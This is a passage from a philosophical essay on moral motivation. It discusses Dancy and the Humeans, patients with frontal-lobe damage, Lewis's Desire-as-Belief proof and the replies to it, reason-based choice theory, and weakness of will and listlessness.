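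Smith would again put the fact in the foreground and the belief and desire in the background, which Dancy's account of desire is meant to rule out. Dancy says that desiring to do something is being motivated to do it, so the desire cannot also be what motivates us. On his view, we are motivated by whatever we see as favouring the action.

Humeans can answer that many desires exist long before the actions they are supposed to explain. In the original example, Ruth wanted to stay dry last week, when the sky was clear and there was nothing to do about it. That desire is distinct from her motivation to pick up her umbrella today, so it could be one of its causes. This reply works best when there is independent evidence of the earlier desire. If the only evidence is the action, Dancy's objection is as strong as Nagel's.

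False beliefs are the main difficulty for Dancy. If a man makes a telephone call because he wrongly believes there are rats in his shoes, it is hard to see how the rats could explain his call. Dancy accepts that an explanation in terms of someone's reasons can be correct even if what the person believed is false, so we can still say that the man's reason for calling was that there were rats in his shoes. Many philosophers find it incredible that something that isn't the case could explain anything. Humeans can explain the call by the man's belief and his desire to be rid of rats, both of which are real. But they then have to distinguish the reason he acted on from the states that explain his action, and give up Davidson's claim that the two are the same.

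### Patients who judge without being moved

Adults with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area of the brain above and behind the eyes, often keep their intelligence and their knowledge of social rules but make disastrous decisions and treat other people badly. Neurologists have called this condition "acquired sociopathy". Jasser (2017), in *Motivational Internalism and Normativity*, recounts the case of EVR, who could still reason well after his injury but needed two hours to get ready for work. Some days he did nothing but shave and wash his hair. He couldn't keep a job and didn't learn from his mistakes.

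Roskies (2003) argues in *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational* that these patients make normal moral judgements but have no inclination to act on them. She calls them "walking counterexamples" to motivational internalism, the thesis that anyone who judges that she ought to do something must be at least somewhat motivated to do it. Internalists could make a weaker claim, for example that moral judgements motivate people whose minds are working properly, but Roskies thinks such claims are too weak to be interesting.

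*Moral judgment and motivation*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes evidence from moral reasoning tests, skin conductance measurements and the patients' own reports. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg devised the reasoning tests, in which people discuss dilemmas such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his dying wife, and researchers score the reasons they give.

Skin conductance measures sweating, which increases when something arouses a person emotionally. Damasio, Tranel and Damasio (1990), in *Individuals with sociopathic behavior caused by frontal damage fail to respond autonomically*, found that patients with frontal damage had abnormal skin conductance responses to socially meaningful stimuli but normal responses to a loud noise, so their bodies could still produce the response. They suggested that when most people consider an action, they partly re-experience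 bodily states that they associate with past rewards and punishments. These states draw their attention to bad consequences and help hold them back. On this hypothesis, the damage stops social situations from producing such states.

Some philosophers suggest that when the patients call an action "wrong", they are only reporting that other people think so. Michael Cholbi rejects this but still doubts that the patients have moral beliefs. He points out that a person can reason well from a moral claim without believing it. For example, she can see that if enslaving people is wrong, then so is selling them, whatever she thinks about slavery.

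Roskies (2006), in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*, replies that the patients also say whether it *is* wrong to sell people, and give the usual answer, which they could not work out from conditional claims alone. Cholbi suggests that they may be giving conventional answers under the pressure of an experiment, but Roskies finds this unlikely, because the patients break social conventions both in and out of the laboratory. The patients also acquired their moral beliefs before the injury. People with hippocampal damage struggle to form new memories, yet nobody doubts that they believe what they remember from before. Roskies thinks we should treat her patients' moral beliefs the same way.

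Cholbi also argues that people who believe something characteristically act as if they do, and these patients don't. Roskies answers that if this means believers *always* act that way, Cholbi is assuming the thesis in dispute. If it means they usually do, the patients could be exceptions. I think this exchange leaves the patients' sincerity fairly secure.

It is less clear that the patients have no motivation at all. Internalism requires only *some* motivation, and a person can be motivated to keep a promise and still break it because she wants something else more. Leary (2017), in *Defending internalists from acquired sociopaths*, disputes Roskies's interpretation of the neuropsychological evidence. An internalist could suggest that the patients' moral judgements do motivate them a little, but less than their desires for immediate rewards. Their behaviour fits this explanation as well as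 it fits Roskies's. Skin conductance results don't rule out either explanation, since they measure emotional arousal, and a weak or calm motive might produce very little.

Jasser describes a gambling experiment that gives the internalist's explanation some support. Players choose cards from four decks, two of which offer larger wins but much larger losses. Most people start with these two decks and switch to the safer ones as the losses mount, but the patients continue to prefer the risky decks. Antonio Damasio thinks the patients still respond to punishment but prefer immediate rewards.

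The experiment also shows that the patients' difficulties extend beyond morality, since they are losing their own money or play money and harming nobody else. Jasser concludes that the damage affects motivation by norms in general, including prudential ones. She thinks internalists should therefore make their claim about what a person judges she ought to do, all things considered. But the revised claim also fails if a patient can sincerely judge that, all things considered, she ought to switch decks, yet have no motivation to do it.

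Jasser and Roskies also disagree about how normal the patients' moral judgements are. Jasser lists insensitivity to the difference between moral and merely conventional rules among their symptoms, while Roskies says they don't seem to have lost this sensitivity. A similar dispute concerns psychopaths, whose condition usually develops without a brain injury. Kumar (2020), in *Psychopathy and internalism*, objects that each side tends to assume its own criterion for what counts as a moral judgement. He argues that psychopaths have a partly impaired capacity for moral judgement, so they are not clear counterexamples to internalism, though he thinks internalism cannot explain their deficits.

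Even if Roskies is right about the patients, their cases count only against the claim that moral judgements *must* motivate. Nagel and Darwall can still say that recognising a reason moves people whose brains are intact. This is compatible with the model Roskies proposes, in which thinking about a moral claim normally activates the brain's emotional and motivational systems, and the damage cuts the connection. An opponent of the Humean theory can say that this connection is how recognising a reason moves us. A Humean can say that it is how a belief engages a desire we already have, and that the patients' weak emotional responses are a sign that the desire is missing or inactive.

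The patients are a bigger problem for anyone who thinks that a moral judgement is itself a motivating state. This includes besire theorists and those Humeans who hold that judging an action wrong means having a kind of desire against it. Both groups would have to say that the injury replaced the patients' old moral judgements with ordinary beliefs, even though the patients still give the same answers to the same questions.

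## What decision theory says about desire and beliefs about the good

The patients with frontal damage show how loosely judgement and motivation may be connected in humans. In "Desire as Belief" (1988) and "Desire as Belief II" (1996), the philosopher David Lewis argued that even perfectly rational agents' desires could not simply match their beliefs about what is good. His argument is a proof in decision theory, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the premises.

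### The Desire-as-Belief thesis

Lewis was a Humean, and he wanted to state the opposing view precisely enough to test it. If believing that something is good can do the work of a desire, then how much a rational agent wants a thing should depend on how confident she is that it is good. Lewis called the simplest version of this idea the Desire-as-Belief thesis:

$$V(A) = P(A^\circ)$$

Here $A$ is any proposition, such as "Ruth's firm will move to a new office". $V(A)$ is how much the agent wants $A$ to be true, on a scale from 0 to 1. $A^\circ$, pronounced "A-halo", is the proposition that $A$ is good, and $P(A^\circ)$ is how strongly the agent believes it. If Ruth is 70% confident that moving would be good, her desire for the move should be 0.7.

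Some Humeans could accept the thesis because, as Bradley and Stefánsson (2016) point out in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, it only concerns rational agents. Smith, for example, allows that rationality may require certain beliefs and desires to occur together, as long as they are separate states. People who think that value depends on desire can also accept the thesis, by reading $A^\circ$ as "$A$ would satisfy my desires". Refuting it would therefore create a problem for many philosophers besides Lewis's opponents. Graham Oddie suggested that an ideal agent would keep her desires in harmony with her beliefs about the good, but if Lewis is right, no fully rational agent can do this.

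### Lewis's proof

Lewis used Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which the value of a proposition is an average over the different ways it might come true:

$$V(A) = \sum_{w} P(w \mid A)\, V(w)$$

Each $w$ is one complete way things might be, and $P(w \mid A)$ is its probability given that $A$ is true. The formula resembles expected utility but applies to any proposition, including ones the agent cannot control. When the agent learns something, her new probability for each proposition is her old probability for it given what she learned.

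Suppose Ruth gives a probability of 1/2 to her firm moving and 1/2 to the move being good, and treats the two as independent. According to the thesis, she should want the move to degree 1/2. A colleague who has seen the board's papers then tells her only that the firm will move, or that moving would be good, or both. That rules out one of the four possibilities and leaves the other three equally likely.

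| Possibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The firm moves, and moving is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The firm moves, and moving is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The firm stays, and moving would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The firm stays, and moving would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |

Moving is good in two of the three remaining possibilities, so Ruth's confidence that it is good has risen from 1/2 to 2/3. According to the thesis, her desire for the move should rise to 2/3 as well. But in Jeffrey's formula, only the possibilities in which the firm moves affect the value of moving, and those two are still equally likely. If moving is worth 1 when it is good and 0 when it isn't, then

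$$V(A) = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0 = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

exactly as before. Ruth would have to want the move to degree 1/2 and to degree 2/3.

This calculation assumes that the colleague's remark changed the probabilities of the four possibilities but not their values. If the values of complete possibilities never change with the agent's beliefs, then learning that $A$ is true cannot change the value of $A$ either, since it does not affect the probabilities given $A$. Philosophers call this assumption Invariance:

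$$V_A(A) = V(A)$$

where $V_A$ stands for the agent's values after she learns $A$.

With Invariance, the contradiction no longer depends on the numbers chosen. If the thesis holds both before and after Ruth learns that the firm will move, then

$$P(A^\circ) = V(A) = V_A(A) = P(A^\circ \mid A)$$

Her belief that moving is good must therefore always be independent of whether the firm moves. But even if it starts out independent, it stops being so when she learns "$A$, or $A$ is good", because this raises $P(A^\circ)$ and leaves $P(A^\circ \mid A)$ unchanged. The exceptions are trivial, such as an agent who was already certain of this. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, add that weakening the thesis to near-equality doesn't help, because the difference can be large.

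*Desire-as-belief revisited* (Bradley and List, 2009) uses a different piece of news in its version of the proof, which makes it easier to see what has gone wrong. Suppose the colleague had told Ruth that "the firm will move" and "moving is good" are not both true. Moving is good in one of the three remaining possibilities, so she is 1/3 confident that it is good. But she also knows that if the firm does move, the move will be a mistake, so it seems she shouldn't want it at all. How much she wants the move depends on how good it would be if it happened, while her confidence that moving is good also depends on possibilities where the firm stays.

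The obvious repair, proposed by Huw Price, is to match desire to a conditional belief, so that $V(A) = P(A^\circ \mid A)$. Lewis's proof does not refute this version. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, reconstructs Lewis's answer. Lewis replied that Price's thesis amounts to one he called Desire by Necessity, on which there is a single objective good and a rational agent wants things to the extent that she expects them to bring it about. Two rational people who began with the same beliefs and had the same evidence would then have to want the same things. Lewis thought Desire by Necessity was the wrong form of anti-Humeanism, but he didn't try to refute it.

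That is a large concession to philosophers like Nagel, who thinks that someone who knows she will need Italian but isn't moved to learn it is failing to respond to a reason. They might readily say that fully rational people with the same information would share their ultimate aims.

### Matching desire to expected goodness

Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, argued that neither side in the dispute needed Lewis's thesis in the first place. Both should say that a rational person wants a thing to the degree that she *expects* good from it:

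$$V(A) = \sum_{g} g \, P(G_g \mid A)$$

Here $G_g$ is the proposition that the world is good to degree $g$. In the two-level example, the goodness Ruth expects given that the firm moves is 1/2 both before and after the colleague speaks. This agrees with Jeffrey's formula because Broome's equation is that formula with the possibilities grouped by how good they are.

Humeans and their opponents can therefore both accept the equation and still disagree about what makes a world good. Broome says a Humean will think people's desires ultimately make it good, and an anti-Humean will deny this.

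Broome's version also allows degrees of goodness, which the simple thesis leaves out. An earlier draft of Bradley and Stefánsson's paper, *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), shows why they matter. Suppose two friends, Ann and Bob, fall off a boat. Ruth is nearly certain that it would be good for Ann to be saved, so on the simple thesis her desire for this is close to 1. But she wants both of them saved about twice as much as she wants Ann alone saved, which would put that desire close to 2, and a probability can't exceed 1. The simple thesis could hold only if Ruth were less than half confident that saving Ann would be good. With six friends in the water, she could be at most 1/6 confident that saving any given one of them would be good.

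The simple thesis gives meaning to wanting one thing "twice as much" as another, because it fixes the scale, with 0 for what is certainly bad and 1 for what is certainly good. A defender therefore can't dismiss such comparisons on the grounds that Jeffrey's theory allows different zero points, which would change the ratios. It seems reasonable to want to save both friends twice as much as only Ann. If it is certainly bad for both to drown, this means being indifferent between saving Ann for certain and an even chance of saving both or neither.

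Expected goodness poses a problem for anti-Humeans, though. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, notes that Broome's equation gives a motivating role only to beliefs about how good complete outcomes are. It is natural to want beliefs about the goodness of particular acts to motivate too. A woman may give money to charity because she believes that *giving this money* is good, and no belief of that kind appears in the equation.

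Broome's thesis may also be vulnerable to a triviality proof. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, treats it as the same thesis as Lewis's Desire by Necessity and argues that it is compatible with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases. The equation is consistent with Jeffrey's theory alone, but perhaps not once these conditions are added.

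### Letting the meaning of "good" vary

Hájek and Pettit accept Lewis's proof but think it leaves a loophole. Lewis assumed that "$A$ is good" picks out the same proposition whoever is thinking about it and whatever else they believe:

$$\forall A\; \exists A^\circ\; \forall \langle P, V\rangle : \; V(A) = P(A^\circ)$$

In words, each proposition $A$ has one halo proposition that works for every combination of beliefs and values. Hájek and Pettit reverse the order:

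$$\forall \langle P, V\rangle\; \forall A\; \exists A^\circ : \; V(A) = P(A^\circ)$$

The halo proposition can now change with the agent's state of mind, much as "I am hungry" expresses different propositions when different people say it. When the colleague speaks, Ruth becomes 2/3 confident in the proposition that "moving is good" expressed before. But the sentence may now express a different proposition, in which she is only 1/2 confident.

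Lewis anticipated this response and thought it too easy. If an agent has enough different degrees of belief, some proposition will have a probability that matches her desire. Ruth's desire to move could satisfy the formula by matching her degree of belief that it will rain on Tuesday. Hájek and Pettit answer that several established ethical theories hold, for independent reasons, that the meaning of "good" or "right" depends on the agent. On one old theory, which G. E. Moore called subjectivism, "moving is good" means that the speaker approves of moving. If Ruth's attitudes change, the conditions under which her statement is true change too.

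A common objection to subjectivism is that it rules out disagreement. If Ruth says moving is good and her colleague says it isn't, subjectivism implies that both have accurately reported their own attitudes. Hájek and Pettit reply that if people assume they are alike in their basic make-up, a difference in attitude suggests that someone has made a mistake, which gives them something to discuss.

Their suggestion is more convincing for "right" than for "good". Suppose the right act for a person is the one that does the most good, judged by her own evidence. What is right for Ruth then depends on her probabilities, even if goodness is the same for everyone. Two people who disagree about what is right because their probabilities differ can still argue about the evidence. An anti-Humean who accepts this keeps a link between desire and beliefs about what is right, but has to give up the idea that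 these beliefs are about a fact independent of the believer's state of mind.

Campbell thinks that the thesis can be saved more directly. Let $H$ be the proposition that a good state of affairs obtains. He derives from the thesis, together with Invariance, that

$$P(A^\circ) = P(H \mid A)$$

Ruth's belief that moving is good would then already be conditional on the firm's moving, so learning that the firm will move could not change her confidence. Belief in $A^\circ$ would always be independent of $A$. Campbell concludes that Lewis begged the question when he treated $A$ and $A^\circ$ as two separate propositions that can vary freely.

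Ruth's case makes this hard to accept. "$A$ is good" entails "$A$, or $A$ is good". Learning something that a proposition entails always raises the proposition's probability, unless that probability was already 0 or 1, or the agent was already certain of what she learned. The colleague's remark must therefore raise $P(A^\circ)$, but it leaves the probability of a good outcome *given that the firm moves* unchanged. So no proposition with a fixed meaning can behave as Campbell's equation requires. Campbell expects an objection along these lines, because Lewis proved in the 1970s that no proposition's probability can systematically match a conditional probability. He answers that this would be a different argument against the thesis, and that Lewis's earlier results are disputed.

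### Giving up Invariance

Bradley and Stefánsson reject the premise that learning $A$ does not change its value. On the usual interpretation of Jeffrey's theory, $V(A)$ measures how welcome the *news* that $A$ is true would be. News one already expects has little value. Someone who is almost certain to survive the day will not be excited to learn that she will, although the opposite news would devastate her.

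Jeffrey's formula has this consequence built in. A tautology, such as "the firm will move or it won't", is never news, so Jeffrey gave it a constant value of 0. Its value must also be the average of the two alternatives:

$$P(A)\,V(A) + P(\neg A)\,V(\neg A) = 0$$

Suppose Ruth thinks there is an even chance that the firm will move. News of a move is worth 1 to her, and news that it is staying is worth −1. Rumours then raise her probability of a move to 0.9. The two values are still 2 apart, but their probability-weighted average must remain 0, so news of a move is now worth only 0.2 and news of staying is worth −1.8. Once she is certain that the firm will move, news of the move is worth nothing. Invariance is false for any value that changes with probability in this way.

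Lewis defended Invariance by arguing that a complete possibility includes a full account of what is good, so we don't need to consult our own opinions to value it. He said he would have to value highly a possibility in which pain was the only good and everyone was about to suffer terribly forever, although he gave it almost no chance of being actual. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* replies that this argument requires every proposition to have a halo, including complete possibilities, so some complete possibilities must contain claims about their own goodness. Anti-Humeans can accept halos such as "it would be good if it rained tomorrow" without accepting propositions about their own goodness.

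This reply removes Lewis's reason for thinking that anti-Humeans are *committed* to Invariance, but it doesn't show that Ruth's desire for the move should rise to 2/3 when the colleague speaks. Bradley and Stefánsson face a further puzzle. Broome's equation also appears to imply Invariance, because learning $A$ does not change the probability of any fixed proposition given $A$. They solve this by letting the content of propositions about degrees of goodness change as the agent's values change, so the meaning of "good" shifts in their account too.

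Objectivists about ethics may find it strange for Ruth's confidence that moving is good to depend on how likely the move is. It is odd to become less sure that rescuing Ann is good after hearing that she is safe. Bradley and Stefánsson answer that only the numbers change, and that an objective ranking of complete possibilities from better to worse can stay the same. That is reasonable if "good" means something like "better than expected". But someone who measures value from a fixed zero point keeps Invariance, and so still has to deal with Lewis's proof.

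Bradley and List show that Invariance is compatible with a restricted version of the thesis. They separate factual propositions from evaluative ones, and treat each complete possibility as a full set of facts paired with a full account of what is valuable. If the agent's beliefs about facts are independent of her beliefs about value, the probability of each pair is the product of the probabilities of its two parts. Learning a purely factual proposition then never changes her evaluative beliefs. The proof relies on the agent learning "$A$, or $A$ is good", which mixes facts with values and so is not purely factual, and the proof therefore fails.

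The separation is hard to maintain for everyday judgements. If Ruth learned that the new office is full of asbestos, she would surely become less confident that moving is good. Bradley and List recognise that it will not always hold, and consider the thesis least objectionable when restricted to complete descriptions of the facts. A full description of the move already includes the asbestos, so there is no further fact to learn. But this restriction brings them close to Broome, since only beliefs about complete states of affairs are then guaranteed to match desires.

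They also give a reason for abandoning Invariance whenever facts and values *are* correlated. In their example, people judge athletes by decathlon results. Someone who is good at the high jump and poor at sprinting will prefer a standard of athleticism that favours jumpers. If he learned that he would sprint unexpectedly well, he might prefer a different standard. Unsurprisingly, his evaluations change with his beliefs about what will happen.

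Williams would resist the proof at a similar point. Even if people should always update their beliefs in the way the proof assumes, it doesn't follow that a person could learn any given proposition without learning anything else. It isn't obvious that we can learn something purely factual without changing our views at all about what is good, all things considered.

### Causal decision theory

Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, suggested replacing Jeffrey's decision theory instead. Jeffrey's formula weights outcomes by how likely they are *given* an act, which many philosophers think gives the wrong advice in Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a player can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a second box containing a small sum. A reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the opaque box if it predicted that she would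 take only that one. Taking both boxes is evidence that the opaque box is empty but cannot make it empty. Jeffrey's formula therefore recommends taking only the opaque box. Causal decision theorists weight outcomes by what an act would bring about, and they recommend taking both.

If we measure desire in this causal way, learning that $A$ is true can change the value of $A$, and Lewis's proof no longer works as he stated it. Lewis was a causal decision theorist, but he thought that we should use the causal theory to decide which acts to choose and Jeffrey's to decide what to want. Williams gives this view some support. If the player woke up the next day having forgotten what she did, and cared only about money, she would hope that she had taken one box. But it sounds odd to say that she wants, all things considered, to take one box, can easily do so, and is rational not to.

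Williams argues that causal decision theory doesn't rescue the thesis. On two standard versions of the theory, agents who know enough about chances or about what causes what still face the contradiction. Another version, known as "imaging", avoids it by using a theory of counterfactuals to determine what *would* happen if the agent acted. But Williams thinks this version gives terrible advice. In his example, the devil offers a game in which a player flips a coin many times. If every flip lands heads, she goes to hell, and otherwise she wins two sweets. If she refuses to play, she gets one sweet. On some leading theories of counterfactuals, it is simply true that the coin wouldn't land heads every time, so imaging gives hell no weight and recommends playing for the extra sweet.

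Williams admits that this objection relies on particular theories of counterfactuals, but he expects similar trouble wherever imaging departs from the known chances. The example of Ann and Bob also counts against a causal version of the simple thesis, since that version has no degrees of goodness either.

Byrne and Hájek suggested that anti-Humeans could also reply that Lewis's proof applies only to hyper-idealised rational agents, or that decision theory cannot express their view at all. The idealisation matters a good deal when asking what moves people. Nagel and Darwall claim that recognising a reason can lead someone to act, but not that the strength of the resulting desire equals a probability. Lewis's proof does not rule out a belief producing a desire of some other strength.

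### Preferences that follow from reasons

Standard decision theory takes an agent's preferences among fully described outcomes as given. New information can change what she thinks an act will lead to, but not how she ranks the outcomes. In *A reason-based theory of rational choice* (2013), Dietrich and List call this picture "paradigmatically Humean" and propose a model of where the preferences come from.

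In their model, a reason is a proposition that is true of some alternatives and not others, such as "it is quick". At any time, some set $M$ of these propositions motivates the agent. She also has a weighing relation, written $\geq$ below, which ranks *sets* of reasons against each other. If $M_x$ is the set of motivating reasons that are true of alternative $x$, then she likes $x$ at least as much as $y$ exactly when

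$$M_x \geq M_y$$

Two axioms connect her preferences to her reasons:

- If exactly the same motivating reasons are true of two alternatives, she is indifferent between them.
- If new reasons start to motivate her but none of them is true of either alternative, her preference between the two stays the same.

Anyone whose preferences come from a weighing relation must satisfy both conditions, because in each case the sets she is comparing give her no grounds to do otherwise. Conversely, if she satisfies both conditions, and if whenever two sets of reasons could each motivate her the reasons they share could too, then her preferences in all her motivational states follow from one unchanging weighing relation.

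Suppose Ruth is choosing between taking a diesel taxi and walking to see her client, and only speed motivates her. The taxi is quick and walking is not, so the taxi's set of motivating properties is {quick} and the set for walking is empty. She ranks {quick} above the empty set, so she prefers the taxi. Later, the taxi's pollution, which she always knew about, starts to motivate her too. The taxi's set becomes {quick, polluting}, while the set for walking stays empty. If her weighing relation ranks the empty set above {quick, polluting}, she will now prefer to walk.

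Her preference has reversed although she learned nothing new and her weighing relation did not change. Dietrich and List (2009) had modelled changes of this kind in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*. The axioms still limit how Ruth's preferences can change. If she started to care about whether a journey involves flying, that could not change her preference between the taxi and walking, since neither involves flying.

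The model can also predict choices Ruth has never faced. Suppose an electric taxi becomes available that is quick and, in her view, doesn't pollute. Its set is {quick}, and her earlier choice showed that she ranks {quick} above the empty set. She should therefore prefer the electric taxi to walking, and walking to the diesel taxi. If she refuses the electric taxi too, either some other reason is motivating her or the model is wrong about her.

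Being able to add another motivating reason after the fact is a weakness of the model, because almost any change of mind will then fit it. The model explains a reversal only when there is separate evidence of what had begun to motivate the person, such as what she mentions or pays attention to. The philosopher Schwarz regards the theory as a rebranded version of multi-attribute utility theory (a standard method of valuing options by their separate features) with some added flexibility.

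This flexibility helps explain choices that depend on context. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, discuss a dinner guest who never takes the largest slice of cake because it would be impolite. She may take a certain slice when a larger one is on the plate and refuse the same slice when it is the largest left. No fixed ranking of slices fits both choices, but a single weighing relation can explain them if one of her motivating reasons is "it is the largest on offer". Dietrich and List distinguish this from cases in which the context changes *which* features motivate someone, as when a label makes a shopper think about her diet. They suggest that such changes often lie behind framing effects, where a different description of the same options changes what people choose.

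Dietrich and List present their model as an alternative to the Humean picture, but it supports neither side of the dispute about motivation. They say the weighing relation could be judgements about which combinations of features are better, or dispositions to prefer some combinations to others. They also leave open what makes a proposition motivating. When pollution starts to matter to Ruth, Sinhababu could say that she always had some aversion to dirty air and that something has now brought it to her attention. Darwall could say that she has recognised a reason that had not moved her before. Both would write down the same set $M$ and weighing relation.

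## Whether wanting something is enough for acting on it

In decision theory, an agent chooses the option it prefers, but people don't always seem to do this. Suppose Ruth again wants to stay dry, but this time her umbrella is upstairs. She thinks it would be best to fetch it, yet she walks out without it.

### Davidson's puzzle about weakness of will

Davidson gave the modern debate its starting point in a 1970 essay, "How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?". People show weakness of will, in his sense, when they act intentionally although they judge that something else they could do would be better, all things considered. He was certain that this happens, but he also found two principles self-evident:

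1. If someone wants to do one thing more than another, and believes she is free to do either, then she will do the first if she does either of them intentionally.
2. If someone judges that it would be better to do one thing than another, then she wants to do it more.

These principles seem to rule out weakness of will. If Ruth judges that fetching the umbrella would be better than leaving it, she must want to fetch it more. She therefore can't leave it intentionally if she believes she is free to fetch it.

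According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008), R. M. Hare thought that judging "I ought to do this" involves commanding oneself to do it, and that anyone who sincerely accepts such a command obeys it if she can. On this view, people who seem weak-willed either can't resist, like Medea in her fury, or say they ought to act differently but mean only that *other people* would say so. J. L. Austin gives an example that fits neither description. At a college dinner with one portion of ice cream per person, he is tempted to take two, and does. He doesn't snatch them or lose control of himself, and he may well think he shouldn't take them.

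Weakness of will need not involve temptation. Davidson imagines relaxing in bed and remembering that he hasn't brushed his teeth. His teeth are strong, one night won't matter, and getting up may spoil his sleep, so he judges that he would do better to stay in bed. But the feeling that he ought to brush them is too strong, and he gets up, acting out of duty against his own judgement.

Davidson based his solution on a comparison between reasons for action and signs of the weather. A falling barometer makes rain almost certain, and a red sky at night makes a dry next day almost certain. When both signs appear, we can't conclude both that it will almost certainly rain and that it almost certainly won't, so each sign supports its conclusion without establishing it. Similarly, Davidson thought, the fact that a remark would be a lie counts against making it, and the fact that it would save a life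 counts in favour, but neither fact alone settles whether making it is better.

He wrote the agent's judgement about all her reasons together as

$$pf(a \text{ is better than } b,\; e)$$

where $e$ is everything she considers relevant and $pf$, short for "prima facie", means that $e$ supports the judgement that $a$ is better than $b$. This still only relates a judgement to its grounds. It does not entail the plain judgement "$a$ is better than $b$", and Davidson's two principles concern only plain judgements. So Ruth can think that everything she knows favours fetching the umbrella, and leave it, without violating either principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such a person to Hercule Poirot when he sees that the evidence points to Colonel Mustard but hasn't yet concluded that Mustard is guilty.

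On this account Ruth is irrational, though not self-contradictory. She is irrational because she violates what Davidson calls the principle of continence, which requires people to do what they judge best on the basis of all the available reasons. The tiring stairs give her a reason to leave the umbrella, but she has no reason to let that reason prevail over the better ones.

Michael Bratman objected that people can go further than Poirot, reaching a plain judgement about what is best, and still not act on it. His character Sam is depressed and drinking a bottle of wine, although he needs a clear head in the morning. When a friend asks how he can think it best to drink, Sam answers that he thinks it best to abstain but is drinking anyway. Davidson has to say that Sam never quite reached the plain judgement that abstaining would be better, but nothing about Sam suggests this.

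If Sam's case is possible, one of the two principles is false, and most of those who accept the case reject the second. Alfred Mele argues that how strongly a desire motivates someone may not match how highly she values its object. A reward that is close, for example, may attract her more than she thinks it should. Sam can therefore judge that abstaining is better and still have a stronger desire to drink. Humeans can welcome this explanation because it leaves the first principle intact, since Sam did what he most wanted to do. Ordinary weakness of will is thus evidence that judging an action better is not enough for doing it, but it does not yet show that wanting is also not enough.

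Philosophers also dispute whether weakness of will is always irrational. Huckleberry Finn thinks he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped slavery, but fails to because he is fond of Jim. Nomy Arpaly describes Emily, who has always thought it best to finish her doctorate in chemistry. Emily has no talent for the subject and is increasingly miserable, but discounts these facts whenever she reconsiders. If she leaves on impulse, she acts against her judgement but does what most of her beliefs and desires support. Those who think weakness of will is always irrational reply that her reasoning is still defective, because she ignored her own conclusion. Both claims can be true, since most of her beliefs and desires could support leaving even if she decided to leave through defective reasoning.

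### Listlessness

Some people seem to do too little rather than the wrong thing. Michael Stocker wrote in 1979 that tiredness, despair or a feeling of futility may make a person less and less motivated to pursue what is good, even though they see just as much good to be had as before. Mele's example is Eve, who becomes severely depressed after unexpectedly losing her husband and children. She still believes she has a duty to look after her sick uncle, but is no longer motivated to do it.

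To show that someone can believe she must do something and have no desire to do it, Mele imagines a planet where most adults have a standing desire to do what morality requires, and never act morally without it. A woman there becomes depressed after a trauma and reports that she has lost all motivation to do what she believes she must. Lie-detector tests, brain scans and behavioural tests suggest that she has the belief but no corresponding desire.

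Smith (1997) warns that this argument proves more than many of its admirers want. We can just as easily imagine that the psychologists test whether an unmotivated woman is also perfectly rational, and that she passes. Anyone persuaded by the first story should be persuaded by the second, and would have to give up even the modest claim, which Smith defends, that moral beliefs motivate *rational* people. Smith adds that Mele begs the question by assuming that the planet's inhabitants need a general desire to be moral, since Mele's opponents think that a moral belief can motivate without one.

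Another commentary on Mele, published by the online review service BEARS, suggests that at least some moral beliefs cannot form without motivation, so a listless person may be unable to form them. This suggestion is more plausible for new beliefs than for Eve's, which she could have held for years. *Depression, listlessness, and moral motivation* (2011) objects to the use of imaginary patients and argues that listlessness is a credible counterexample only if actual clinical depression produces it.

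Whether Eve's case shows that wanting is not enough for acting depends on what she has lost. Stocker says that a depressed person may lack "the will, interest, desire, or strength", but these are different things. If Eve no longer wants to help her uncle, a Humean can easily explain why she stays at home. If she still wants to help him but lacks the strength, then a desire and a belief are not enough to make her act.

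Swartzer (2015), in *Humean Externalism and the Argument from Depression*, turns this into a dilemma for Humeans who use depression against their opponents. Their argument assumes that if a person can be in a mental state without being motivated, that state is never the ultimate source of motivation. This rules out Eve's moral belief as the ultimate source. But it seems just as possible for depression to leave someone's desires in place and stop them from moving her, in which case desires are ruled out too. A Humean might answer that desires motivate people under normal conditions, and that depression interferes. But Swartzer points out that those who think moral judgements can motivate could then give the same answer about Eve's belief.

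Humeans could also insist that a state that doesn't motivate Eve at all is not a desire. On an action-based theory of desire this is true by definition, but it makes the claim that desire is enough for action uninformative. Either way, Eve's case doesn't refute Davidson's first principle, which covers only what she will do *if* she intentionally does one of two things. Lying in bed and doing neither is consistent with it.

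### Kant and Korsgaard on taking up a desire

Kant thought that a desire never directly determines a free agent's will. In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), he claimed that an incentive can lead someone to act only if she has taken it up into a maxim, which is a principle she acts on. Suppose Ruth is hungry and sees biscuits on a colleague's desk. On Kant's view, her hunger can lead her to eat one only if she has adopted a principle, such as helping herself when she's hungry and nobody will mind.

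Davidson was not a Kantian, but his essay gives a reason to take this idea seriously. Philosophers often picture weakness of will as a fight between reason and passion, which passion wins. Davidson objected that in this picture the agent's action merely reflects the outcome of the fight, so it's unclear how we could blame her. Another picture adds the will as a judge that decides between the two. But this brings back the original puzzle, because the will must then find that reason has the better case and still decide for passion.

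Christine Korsgaard's version of Kant's view is based on self-consciousness. A dog that wants a biscuit goes and gets it, but a person can notice that she wants one and ask herself whether to act on that desire. Korsgaard thinks that once the person has asked, the strength of the desire can't settle the question, and she has to decide whether to treat the desire as a reason. On this view, people choose both what to do and the end for which they do it.

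Humeans can agree that Ruth asks the question and say that her other desires determine her answer. She also wants to be honest and to stay on good terms with her colleague, and thinking about the biscuit makes her aware of these desires. Sinhababu argues, against Korsgaard, that agents cannot choose the aims for which they act.

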